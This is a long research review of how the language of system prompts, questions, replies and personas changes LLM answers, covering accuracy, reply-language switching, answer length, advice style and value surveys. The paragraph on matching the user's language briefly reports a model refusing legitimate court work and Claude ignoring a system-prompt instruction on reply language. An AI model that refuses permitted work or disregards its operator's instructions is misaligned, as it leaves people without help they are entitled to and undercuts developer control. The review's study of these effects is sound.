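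The prompts from the search gave higher mean accuracy than the random prompts, at 62.1% versus 52.1% on Qwen2.5, 41.6% versus 37.6% on Llama and 69.8% versus 61.4% on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues summarise the improvement as 5% to 10% on all their measures, but this overstates some results. Gemma's accuracy on moral questions fell from 66.9% to 64.0%, and the share of maths questions that Llama answered identically in all five languages fell from 2.7% to 1.1%. The random prompts were also an easy baseline to beat, because they can contain demands such as answering like Shakespeare, and dropping those would help without any search. A plain one-line prompt would have been a more useful comparison.

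Even so, a gain of 4 to 10 points from rewording is many times the 0.64 points from matching. The better English prompts also led models to reason more in the user's language, so an English system prompt evidently doesn't force a model to reason in English. With Spanish questions, the share of reasoning steps written in English fell from about 19% to 2%. With Hindi questions it fell only from 26% to 20%, probably because these models were trained on less Hindi.

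The search results may not carry over to larger models. Zhang and colleagues ranked the same prompts on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and correlated the rankings, with 1 meaning identical order. The correlation was 0.70 between the 7B and 14B models, 0.56 between 7B and 32B, and only 0.25 between the smallest model and the largest. A prompt that works well on a small model is therefore only a reasonable first guess for a somewhat larger one.

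### Emotions in Japanese stories

If matching helps anywhere, one might expect it to help with questions that people from different cultures answer differently. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such questions. Each item describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and asks which of 14 emotions someone in it feels. In one story, you finish your urgent tasks early and secretly play games at your desk. Most native speakers chose amusement in six of the languages and embarrassment in Japanese. A model is right if it picks the emotion that most native speakers of the story's language chose.

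In one experiment, Dai and colleagues varied the language of the task wording separately from the language of the story. With Japanese stories and pictures, Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 30.46% of the time when the task wording was also in Japanese, 44.14% when it was in English and 39.30% when it was in Arabic. There are about 400 such items, so each figure has a sampling error of 4 or 5 points, which can't explain the gap of nearly 14 points between Japanese and English wording. More generally, English wording also gave the best results for both Gemma and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B.

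Dai and colleagues suggest that matching languages might bring out stereotypes in the model, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that Gemma follows English instructions better, though that can't be the whole explanation. Arabic wording also beat Japanese, and Gemma's Japanese is unlikely to be much worse than its Arabic.

The answer options are another possible cause. The wording that changed language included the list of 14 emotions, and translated emotion words don't mean quite the same thing. The Japanese list translates "amusement" as *tanoshimi*, which usually means enjoyment or something to look forward to. It is closer in meaning to the Japanese options for happiness and contentment than "amusement" is to the English ones. A model could interpret the scene the same way under both wordings and still pick a different option. An experiment could test this by keeping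 the Japanese instruction but numbering the options or giving them in both languages.

The experiment varied the language of the task wording and the answer options, not of a developer's standing instructions, so it provides little evidence about system prompts. Its results are evidence against the idea that using more of a language brings a model's answers closer to those of that language's speakers. However, Dai and colleagues kept only situations for which three AI models had given different answers in different languages, so language probably affects the answers more here than in everyday questions.

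Translating the question itself can have the opposite effect. On the culturally grounded tasks in *CulturALL* (2026), English translations of the prompts scored 36.40%, about 8 points below the native-language originals. Both results could be explained if English helps a model understand the task, but translating the question loses details needed for the answer. Writing the instructions in English but leaving a Japanese story untranslated may keep those details. However, the two tests used different questions and models, and nobody has tried both kinds of translation on the same items.

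### Translation with GPT-5.2

*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.2 as a Spanish-Chinese translator, with all instructions in the user's message and no system prompt. The model translated four editorials from the newspaper *El País* using four kinds of prompt in three languages, which produced 48 translations. Two professional translators marked the errors. Each translation started with 10 points and lost from 0.1 points for a minor error to 0.5 for a major one.

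Scores differed between prompt languages by at most 0.13 points, or about one minor error per editorial, and the difference was not statistically significant. What the prompt included changed the score by up to 0.82 points. A bare request to translate scored 7.84, and adding either an expert role or the article's background raised the score to about 8.3. A prompt that gave the role, background, readers and purpose scored 8.66.

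A role helped GPT-5.2, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that roles went with lower accuracy. The difference may be due to how well the roles suited the tasks. GPT-5.2 was told to be an expert translator of Spanish news, which matched its task, but their random prompts might tell a model to be a mathematician and then ask it a moral question. Four editorials are too few to rule out a small effect of language. Spanish and Chinese are two of the best-represented languages in training data, so the result may not hold for Thai or Swahili.

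### Whether to match the user's language

The evidence gives developers little reason to translate a short, general system prompt. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of less than one point from matching its language to the user's, and Kubrak and colleagues found a small overall advantage for English. In tests by Moon and colleagues, changing the language of the instructions changed GPT-5's scores by no more than a point. Refusals may be an exception. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, found that one model refused legitimate court work less often when the two languages matched, although they consider the result tentative. Long prompts may be another exception, given Mason's results with a translated coding prompt.

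The language of other parts of the prompt deserves more attention. Tool definitions are best left in English, at least for models like those Kubrak and colleagues tested. The user's message should usually be left untranslated, especially if the answer depends on local customs. The best language for task wording and answer options is less certain, because English worked better for Gemma but the reason is unclear.

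Which part of the prompt changes language probably matters because the model uses each part differently. It can follow a rule such as "be concise" even if it understands the rule only roughly. To call a tool, it must reproduce exact names from the tool's definition and fill in values from the query, so a small mistake makes the whole call fail. Scoring adds to this difference, since a program that requires an exact match marks as wrong small mistakes that a human judge of a translation would barely notice. Reasoning before answering may help prevent such mistakes. In Kubrak and colleagues' tests, the version of the smallest Qwen3 model that reasons first beat the ordinary version in 96 of 112 comparisons, and it did better with both English and Arabic queries.

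No crossed test of the leading models of late 2026 seems to have appeared, so it is unknown how far these findings apply to them. The nearest results are for GPT-5.2, which was tested without a system prompt, and for the SEATauBench agents, whose policies were never translated on their own. Such a test would need only 112 runs per model if it used Kubrak and colleagues' eight language combinations on 14 task types, or 56 if it varied only the languages of the system prompt and the query.

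## Open-ended answers: reply language and native-speaker personas

Most of the tests so far used questions with a right answer. People also ask chat assistants for explanations and personal advice, where many answers are acceptable and differences in length, tone and recommendation matter more. The reply language is also important, and often nobody specifies it.

### When the user changes language

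In a conversation that stays in one language, chat models almost always reply in that language. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, tested what happens when the user switches languages. They took 182 English conversations from MultiChallenge, a test of how well models remember what came earlier, and translated them into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. Only the last user message changed language. The test supplied all the earlier messages, including the assistant's replies. In one conversation, the user asks for a list of sociological issues with at most four words per theory, and the model has to keep to that limit when a later question arrives in another language.

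The table shows how often the reply was in the language of that last message, in percent, averaged over the four languages.

| Model | Switch from English | Switch to English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3 | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1 | 7.7 |
| Command R+ | 89.3 | 0.8 |

When the user switched from English to another language, all five models usually followed by replying in the new language. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, had the lowest rate, 73.1%, for switches to Chinese. When the user switched to English, GPT-5 nearly always followed, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always kept replying in the previous language. Gemini followed less often in longer conversations, with its rate falling from 82.4% in those of three to five turns to 60.9% in those of eleven or more.

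Kim and colleagues describe Claude and Command R+ as "context-anchoring", meaning that they keep to the language of the conversation so far. That fits only half of the results, because Claude didn't stay in English when the user switched to Spanish. Claude seems instead to reply in whichever language is not English. Perhaps Spanish text in the training data is a good sign that someone wants Spanish, whereas English text appears in all sorts of conversations. It is harder to explain why Claude followed 81.3% of switches from Spanish to Arabic but only 19.2% of those from Arabic to Spanish. The automatic scorer checked only whether a reply was in the expected language, so some of the misses may be replies in English.

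Adding "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message" to the system prompt made almost no difference. Claude followed 7.1% of switches to English with the instruction and 7.7% without it, while GPT-5 followed 94.0% and 95.1%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is deeply embedded. This is surprising, because Moon and colleagues found that even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 followed simple system prompts about 96% of the time. A useful follow-up would check that the software passed the instruction to the models, and try the same sentence in the user's last message.

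Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which appeared after Claude Opus 4.5, lets developers stop users from changing the reply language. It also discusses a system prompt that begins "Respond only in formal English" and a user who writes in French. The developer may have wanted formality and not thought of French speakers, or may have wanted English in every case. If the rest of the system prompt doesn't settle the matter, the model might reply formally in both languages. When a system prompt does cover the situation, the model should generally follow it unless doing so is unsafe, unethical or against Anthropic's guidelines. By that standard, Claude should have replied in English when the system prompt told it to follow the latest message. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) asks more generally for good judgement in situations that instructions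 don't address.

A model that replies in an unexpected language may still have understood the task. Claude completed 49.9% of the tasks correctly after a switch to English and 48.5% when the whole conversation was in the other language. Kim and colleagues report stable accuracy for all five models, but GPT-5 fell from 58.7% without the switch to 52.5% with it, and did worse after the switch in each of the four languages. GPT-5 was the best at following the switch, and may have lost a little accuracy by doing so.

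### Asking for a reply in another language

A user can also request a reply language outright. Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, a different team from the one behind SEATauBench, measured what this does to the length of answers. They put 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life to five models, in English and in Norwegian, and wanted replies in each of the two languages. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4-multimodal, all of them now old. The team kept only the questions for which a model had produced all four replies, which left 337 replies in each cell. These are the mean lengths in words:

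| | Reply in English | Reply in Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt in English** | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| **Prompt in Norwegian** | 268.2 | 344.6 |

This is a two-by-two design like the invented neighbour example, so the same arithmetic applies. Replies to English prompts averaged (427.8 + 203.8) ÷ 2 = 315.8 words and replies to Norwegian prompts (268.2 + 344.6) ÷ 2 = 306.4, so the main effect of switching the prompt to Norwegian is only −9.4 words. Norwegian replies averaged 274.2 words and English replies 348.0, so the main effect of switching the reply to Norwegian is larger, at −73.8 words.

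The interaction is much larger than either main effect. Under an English prompt, Norwegian replies were on average 224.0 words shorter than English ones. Under a Norwegian prompt, they were 76.4 words longer. The interaction is therefore 76.4 − (−224.0) = 300.4 words, far too large to be due to chance. Replies averaged 386.2 words when prompt and reply shared a language and 236.0 when they didn't, a difference of about 150 words, or half the interaction.

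Nguyen and colleagues present the result differently, reporting "main effects" of −159.7 words for a Norwegian prompt and −224.3 for a Norwegian reply. Both figures are measured from the English-English cell, so each is the effect of changing one language while the other stays English. They are correct in that sense, but a developer who took −159.7 as the average effect of prompting in Norwegian would be wrong by 150 words. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the prompt's language shortens English replies by 37% and Norwegian replies by 41%. In both cases, replies are shorter when the prompt is in the other language, which is Norwegian for the English replies and English for the Norwegian ones.

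The mismatched prompts were also the only ones with an explicit instruction about language. An English question meant to get a Norwegian reply began with "answer in Norwegian:", and a Norwegian question meant to get an English reply began with the Norwegian for "answer in English". The matched prompts contained only the question. The paper acknowledges this in an appendix, although its abstract calls the comparisons "confound-free". The word "answer" may itself prompt a brief reply, as it does on an exam. Adding "answer in English:" to the English questions and its Norwegian counterpart to the Norwegian ones would show how much of the 150 words comes from the instruction. With 68 questions in each language and five models, this would take only 680 more replies.

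The paper offers other explanations, such as human raters rewarding long English answers during training, or a shortage of long Norwegian texts to learn from. If either were right, English replies would be longer than Norwegian ones whatever the language of the prompt. But Norwegian questions got longer replies in Norwegian than in English, which the extra instruction could explain.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. The next table covers English prompts only.

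| Model | Words in English | Words in Norwegian | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 542.5 | 157.1 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 440.9 | 175.3 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 661.3 | 345.8 | 48% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 324.0 | 213.5 | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 170.9 | 126.2 | 26% |

When the prompt was in English, Norwegian replies were 52% shorter than English replies in words but only 25% shorter in tokens (an average of 459.9 against 614.1), because the tokenizer splits a Norwegian word into about 2.3 tokens and an English word into 1.4. Norwegian replies to Norwegian prompts averaged 804.3 tokens. The paper concludes that a large part of the shortening reflects the tokenizer. That applies to the number of tokens in a reply, but not to the amount of text the reader receives. Norwegian replies to English prompts were also 54% shorter in characters, a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

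The paper gives no token count for English replies to Norwegian prompts. At 1.4 tokens per word, they would average about 385 tokens. Replies in a different language from the prompt would then average roughly 420 tokens, compared with 710 for replies in the same language. The gap may have been larger without the limit on reply length, which was 1,000 tokens for three of the models. Of the 110 replies that ended without final punctuation, 58 were Norwegian replies to Norwegian prompts, so the limit probably lowered the average for that group most.

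### What the shorter replies leave out

Nguyen and colleagues used LaBSE to check whether the content stayed the same. LaBSE turns texts in many languages into vectors that point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings. The four replies to a question had an average similarity of 0.83, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The researchers take this as a sign that the models preserved the content. It is hard to say whether 0.83 is high, though, because they give no figure for two replies to different questions or for two English replies to the same question. GPT-4o's Norwegian replies must have left something out, since they were less than a third as long as its English ones.

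Some of the content changed with the reply language. Asked in English which brands of infant formula to use when breastfeeding isn't possible, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied in English with American brands such as Similac and Enfamil. With "answer in Norwegian:" in front of the same question, it listed "recommended brands in Norway" and told the parent to check that the product met the Norwegian health authorities' requirements. The request for Norwegian evidently served as a clue to where the parent lived. This helps a parent in Oslo, but not a Norwegian family trying to buy formula in Texas.

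Refusals also differed by language, with all 26 missing replies coming from Norwegian prompts. Six were to the question of whether it is ethical to genetically modify humans, which three models left unanswered when asked in Norwegian. Those three were the ones that ran on Microsoft's Azure service, so Azure's content filter may be responsible rather than the models.

### Which action the model recommends

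Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, studied the advice that models give. They collected 600 questions from an English-language web forum on interpersonal problems, such as how to ask a father-in-law to stop entering the house unannounced. They machine-translated the questions into twelve other languages. Eight models answered them: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five open Gemma and Qwen models.

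They wanted to know whether telling a model in English that it is a native speaker of another language can replace using that language. A researcher studying a model's advice to Korean speakers can ask in Korean, have the model answer in Korean, and translate the answer. It is easier to keep everything in English and add "You are a native Korean speaker." Researchers use similar shortcuts when they name a country in a value survey or give a model a bilingual persona in a psycholinguistic test.

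In one task the model chose among three kinds of action. Confrontation meant raising the issue directly, even politely, with the other person or with someone in authority. Redirection meant taking a less direct route, such as mediation or a different channel of communication. Disengagement meant pausing or reducing contact. The table shows the percentage of choices for each kind, averaged over the models and the twelve languages.

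| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original English | 34.1 | 52.0 | 13.9 |
| In English, after translation into another language and back | 35.4 | 50.3 | 14.3 |
| In another language, with a request to answer in English | 30.1 | 54.6 | 15.3 |
| In another language, with a request to answer in that language | 28.8 | 57.6 | 13.5 |
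| In English, with a native-speaker persona | 32.3 | 53.4 | 14.3 |

Asking in the other language and requesting an answer in it lowered the share of confrontation by 5.3 points. The native-speaker persona lowered it by 1.8 points. Mistranslation is unlikely to be the main reason for the larger drop, because translating the question into another language and back raised the share slightly.

Most of the drop came with the language of the question and the instruction before it, and only 1.3 points with the requested reply language. But the task is a weak test of reply language, because the options were always in English and the model always had to respond with one of the three English labels.

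The gap between the two methods also comes mainly from three models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 30.4% of the time with the persona and 19.3% in the other language. The figures were 36.8% and 29.4% for GPT-5.5, and 37.1% and 31.7% for GPT-4o. Across the five open models the average gap was less than one point, and two of the Gemma models chose confrontation slightly less often with the persona. Won and Hu's finding that personas favour confrontation therefore applies mostly to commercial models.

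The languages differed too. These are the percentages for confrontation:

| Languages | English, after translation and back | Asked and answered in the language | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 33.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1 | 27.5 | 31.5 |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3 | 30.7 | 33.4 |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 37.2 | 34.1 | 37.0 |

Both methods put the four groups in the same order. In the persona prompts, only the name of the language differed between groups, so the order must come from what the models associate with speakers of Japanese or German, for example. Those associations may be accurate or just stereotypes. When the models answered in each language, the order could have come from the same associations or from advice that people have written in that language.

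### Tone and practical guidance

The models also wrote free-form advice. Won and Hu measured its wording with LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as positive tone. They also had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as formality and concreteness. GPT-4o also rated eight kinds of practical guidance, including planning the next steps, solving problems and thinking through consequences. The table gives some of the differences from the plain English answers, in standard deviations.

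| Measure | Asked in another language, answered in English | Asked and answered in another language, then translated | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to feelings and relationships | −0.12 | −0.38 | −0.59 |
| Emotional expressiveness | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| Positive tone | +0.08 | 0.00 | +0.18 |
| Practical guidance, all eight kinds | −0.32 | −0.54 | −0.98 |

In the choice task, persona answers stayed closer to English answers without a persona than answers in the other language did. In the open-ended task they differed more, so a persona doesn't simply have a weaker version of the language's effect. Persona answers used more words of support and belonging than answers written in the other language, but they were less concrete, less formal and gave less help with carrying out the advice.

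One question came from someone whose boyfriend always responds to feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer, in translation, suggested telling him "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". Answering in English with the persona of a native Korean speaker, GPT-5.5 suggested a sterner speech warning him that "we're not solving anything" if he made every discussion about his intentions. In the choice task, the Korean version of this question led to redirection, while the persona led to confrontation.

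The persona reduced practical guidance by nearly the same amount in all four groups of languages, between 0.93 and 1.08 standard deviations. If the models were imitating how Korean or Spanish speakers give advice, the reduction would probably vary more. It seems more likely that any native-speaker persona makes a model write like a person chatting instead of an assistant drawing up a plan. Won and Hu did not try the obvious control, "You are a native English speaker". They did try personas who "grew up using" or "currently use" the language, and those answers still gave less practical guidance than answers written in the language.

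Answer length, which isn't among their measures, is another possible cause. A short answer has less room for steps and consequences, and the Norwegian experiment showed that prompts differing by three words can produce answers of very different lengths. The persona's effect also varied widely between models. It lowered practical guidance by 1.30 standard deviations for GPT-4o but only 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

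The language of the reply seems to affect tone more than the language of the question. Attention to feelings fell by 0.12 when only the question and instruction were in another language, and by 0.38 when the answer was too. Those answers were then translated into English, which may have weakened their tone. Translating the original English answers into Korean and back would measure that effect.

Faulty translation of the questions is a less serious concern. Won and Hu repeated the comparison using only the 56% of translated questions that kept almost the same meaning when translated back into English. The persona answers still contained less of every kind of practical guidance in all twelve languages. A second rater, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with GPT-4o on the direction of 12 of the 13 average differences between the two methods.

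### Real conversations and missing human answers

Differences between languages also appear outside experiments. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) analyses a sample of 309,815 conversations, in the 20 most common languages on the company's chat service, in which users asked three Claude models for something subjective, such as feedback on a plan. Claude labelled which of 339 values each conversation expressed, and the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. After they adjusted for task, topic and the values that users expressed, Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it is.

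Won and Hu's data slightly support this. Answers in Arabic, Persian and Turkish were slightly more positive in tone than those in English (+0.08), and answers in Japanese, Korean and Chinese were slightly less positive (−0.05). The real conversations are weaker evidence that language is the cause, because people who write to Claude in Hindi may differ from those who write in English in age, profession and many other ways. Anthropic names these as possible influences and says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable. The company's constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages.

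None of this research asked people what they would advise. Won and Hu found that models recommend confrontation less often in Korean than in English, but they can't tell whether this brings the advice closer to what Korean speakers would give.

The questions all come from an English-language forum, which would complicate even a survey of Korean speakers. They might find some of the problems odd, or wonder why the writer hadn't mentioned who was older. A better comparison would add questions from a Korean forum, translate them into English, and ask people and models both sets in both languages.

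## Value questionnaires asked in many languages

Surveys of human values provide human answers to compare with a model's, which the advice experiments lack. In the World Values Survey, at least a thousand people in each of dozens of countries answer the same questions about religion, family, politics and ethics. The Values Survey Module, by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, has 24 questions, mostly about work. Researchers use the answers to calculate six scores per country, including one for individualism. To test a model, researchers give it these questions in several languages and check whether, for example, its answers in Turkish resemble those of people in Turkey.

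*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) used only English prompts and found that GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries, unless the prompt named another country. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that the same model could express different values in Chinese and in English. Later studies compare steering a model by language with steering it by naming a country.

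### From answers to a distance

Hofstede's individualism score uses four questions about the ideal job. Respondents rate each feature from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Suppose a model gives these average answers, which are invented:

| Feature of the job | English prompt | Japanese prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Time for personal life | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Job security | 2.0 | 1.8 |
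| Interesting work | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Respect from family and friends | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The formula is 35 × (security − personal time) + 35 × (respect − interesting work) + a constant. The English answers give 35 × 0.4 + 35 × 1.2 = 56, and the Japanese answers give 35 × 0 + 35 × 0.6 = 21. With a constant of 20, the scores are 76 and 41. If Japan's national score is 46, the Japanese prompt has reduced the model's distance from it from 30 points to 5.

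No answer changed by more than 0.4, so small shifts in wording can have large effects on the score. The score also depends on the constant. With a constant of 0, the scores would be 56 and 21, and the English answers would be closer to Japan. Hofstede's published country scores include a constant for each dimension, but these values are not public, so researchers have to choose their own.

A correlation across countries avoids this problem, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change it. It measures whether a model scores higher for countries where people score higher. But a model can rank the countries correctly and still give answers for all of them that are too close to those of Dutch people.

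### Eleven languages, with and without a named country

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of language and named country so far, and it uses correlations. The researchers asked ten models 63 questions in eleven languages, with 24 questions from Hofstede and 39 from the World Values Survey. They paired each language with one country, such as Portuguese with Brazil and Hindi with India, and had native speakers correct the machine translations. They ran each of four versions of the prompt 12 times, which produced 332,640 answers. A 2025 preprint with the same title describes the method in detail. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, are now old.

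One version used the local language and told the model to reply "from the perspective of a human". Another used the local language and named the country, as in "a Turkish person". A third named the country in English. These are the correlations with people's scores on four of Hofstede's dimensions, averaged over the ten models:

| Dimension | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
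|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Motivation towards achievement | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

Over all six dimensions, the average correlation was 0.10 with language alone and 0.28 with language and country. Prompt language therefore moved answers only slightly towards those of the countries where people speak it, and mainly on individualism. Even on that dimension, correlations ranged from 0.79 for GPT-4o to −0.31 for Mistral Large. With only eleven countries, a single correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant.

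Changing the language shifted the answers about as much as naming the country in English did, but naming the country moved them in the right direction more often. On the World Values Survey questions, the spread between countries (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.16 when only the language changed, 0.18 with the country named in English, and 0.21 among people.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté were surprised that combining the two methods worked no better than naming the country in English. On the four dimensions in the table, it worked worse. Translation may have added noise, since the English prompts differ only in the name of the country, while the local-language prompts also differ in the wording of every question and answer scale. The results on Hofstede's questions are consistent with this explanation. Local-language prompts that named a country produced a wider spread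 than the English ones (0.24 against 0.15) but matched people's answers less well.

Whatever the prompt, the models' answers leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. People in these four countries answer similarly, so this is a single tendency. It was clear on the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable. People's answers varied more between countries on this question than on any other (a spread of 0.59), but the models' answers varied little with the language (0.10) and were nearly always tolerant.

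### China, the United States and the middle of the scale

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, put Hofstede's questions to two DeepSeek models and four GPT models in English and in Chinese. In each language, they used a system prompt that steered the model towards the United States, one that steered it towards China, or no such instruction. The table shows how far the models' scores were from each country's, in points per dimension, averaged over the six models. "Country named" means the country in the first column.

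| Distance to | Prompt language | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | English | 37.5 | 26.3 |
| China | Chinese | 31.8 | 29.4 |
| United States | English | 18.2 | 19.0 |
| United States | Chinese | 24.1 | 23.8 |

Naming China moved the answers closer to China by 11.2 points in English and 2.4 points in Chinese, for a main effect of 6.8 points. Switching to Chinese moved them 5.7 points closer when the prompt named no country but 3.1 points further away when it named China, so the main effect of language was 1.3 points. As in the eleven-language study, naming the country in English was the best single method.

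The models differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1's scores came close to China's when it was asked in Chinese, whereas both DeepSeek models' scores stayed closer to those of the United States in every condition. Luther and Brown used a very high randomness setting. They also chose the constants so that the models' scores would centre on 50, so adding or removing a model could change how far all the other models' scores are from each country's.

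Being close to the United States on this measure may not mean much, because a model that gave middling answers to everything would also be closer to the United States than to China. On the country scores that Hofstede's website has long published, a score of 50 on all six dimensions is an average of about 18 points per dimension from the United States and 26.5 from China.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to answer Hofstede's questions as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The models' scores for all the countries clustered near the middle. India had the smallest plain distance between the models' scores and its real ones, but only because its real scores are close to the world average.

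They therefore divided each country's distance from the world average by the model's distance from that country. Always answering with the world average would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany and 1.03 for Japan, but 0.87 for China, 0.66 for Turkey and 0.59 for Bangladesh. It was below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, so the models represented those countries less accurately than the world average would, despite being told which country to represent. Using the country's own language usually helped, but Chinese prompts moved Chinese models away from China, while moving American models towards it.

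The American lean also appears in a test that doesn't depend on Hofstede's scores. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten American and ten Chinese models with thousands of individuals, using 19 ethical questions from the World Values Survey and a 36-item questionnaire on moral values. Their measure of similarity works like a correlation between a model's pattern of ratings and a person's. All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people, by an average of 0.30 on the ethical questions.

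Matching the prompt's language to a participant's nationality raised the similarity by 0.042 on those questions. Switching from English to Chinese therefore narrowed the gap by twice that, about 0.08, because it made the answers more like those of Chinese participants and less like those of Americans. Changing the persona from American to Chinese had almost the same effect, but neither change came close to removing the lean.

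Haslett and colleagues, like Sukiennik and colleagues, gave the instructions in the same language as the question, so their results don't separate the effect of the instructions' language from that of the question's.

### The case that language carries cultural information

The best evidence on the effect of language comes from *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026). The researchers had eight models estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions. They scored these estimates against each country's survey results, with 1 meaning an exact match. To link language and country more firmly, they used only countries where the survey ran in a single language.

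| Prompt | China, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, all models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, persona from the country | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, persona from the country | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

On average, switching to the local language improved the match as much as adding a persona did, and doing both gave nearly the sum of the two gains. Switching language improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. But the gains are small. The Chinese gain of 0.024 amounts to moving the average answer to a four-option question by about 0.07 of a step. For GPT-5, the newest model tested, adding a persona helped much more than switching language, and switching language added almost nothing once the persona was there.

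Part of the gain may come from differences in the questionnaire's wording between languages. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the survey's question about "having casual sex" refers in German to frequently changing partners and in Arabic to sex outside marriage. People in Germany answered the German version, so a model that reads it may match them better simply because it is answering the same question. A stricter test would give the model an English translation of the German wording.

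It makes sense that naming a country would affect a model's answers more than changing the language does. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often give English-centred answers in other languages even though they have the local knowledge, and that they use much more of it when the prompt states the cultural context. Being better at a language doesn't reliably make a model match its speakers better. Rystrøm (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that Google's Gemma models matched a population better where they were better at its language, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent pattern.

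### What a questionnaire can miss

Most of these studies force the model to choose a number. Without the instruction to answer as a human, GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, explaining that an AI needs no leisure time. Averaging these ratings gives a number that describes neither answer, so Rigouts Terryn and Bulté left out all prompts without this instruction, although most earlier studies had relied on them.

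Refusals also depend on the language. Even when told to reply as a human, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 92% of the time in Japanese but 36% in Persian. A Persian score based on those answers may reflect which questions the model answered. In the tests by Haslett and colleagues, five of the 20 models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, refused some ethical questions, such as the one on abortion, all 20 times, so the main comparison excluded them. More models answered when they were assigned a nationality, so adding a persona also changes which models a study can include.

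Small changes in format can also alter the answers. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) reversed the option labels, replaced letters with numbers and tried three styles of prompt. All three common methods of measuring a model's values gave unstable results. The researchers also wrote everyday scenarios, such as a spouse who wants to take in elderly parents, and had the models rate possible actions. A model's answer on the importance of family was only weakly related to the actions it preferred.

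That weak link is a particular problem for the named-country method. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) argues that a prompt naming a nationality mixes up what a model knows about a culture with the values the model itself represents. A model told to answer as an Egyptian is in effect predicting how Egyptians would answer the survey. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) avoids questionnaires because a model can give culturally fitting answers and then ignore them when it gives advice. The native-speaker personas in Won and Hu's advice experiment show that playing a role and using a language can have quite different effects.

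The human baseline is uncertain too. One set of Spanish answers can't match Argentina, Chile and Uruguay if those countries differ, and Hindi prompts are used to represent all of India, including the many people who speak Tamil or Bengali. National averages also hide disagreement within a country. On the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used, the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans' ratings than to those of individual Chinese people. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) therefore replaces the average with a model of how much people in a country agree, and applies it to ten countries with different degrees of ethnic diversity.

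### Newer models

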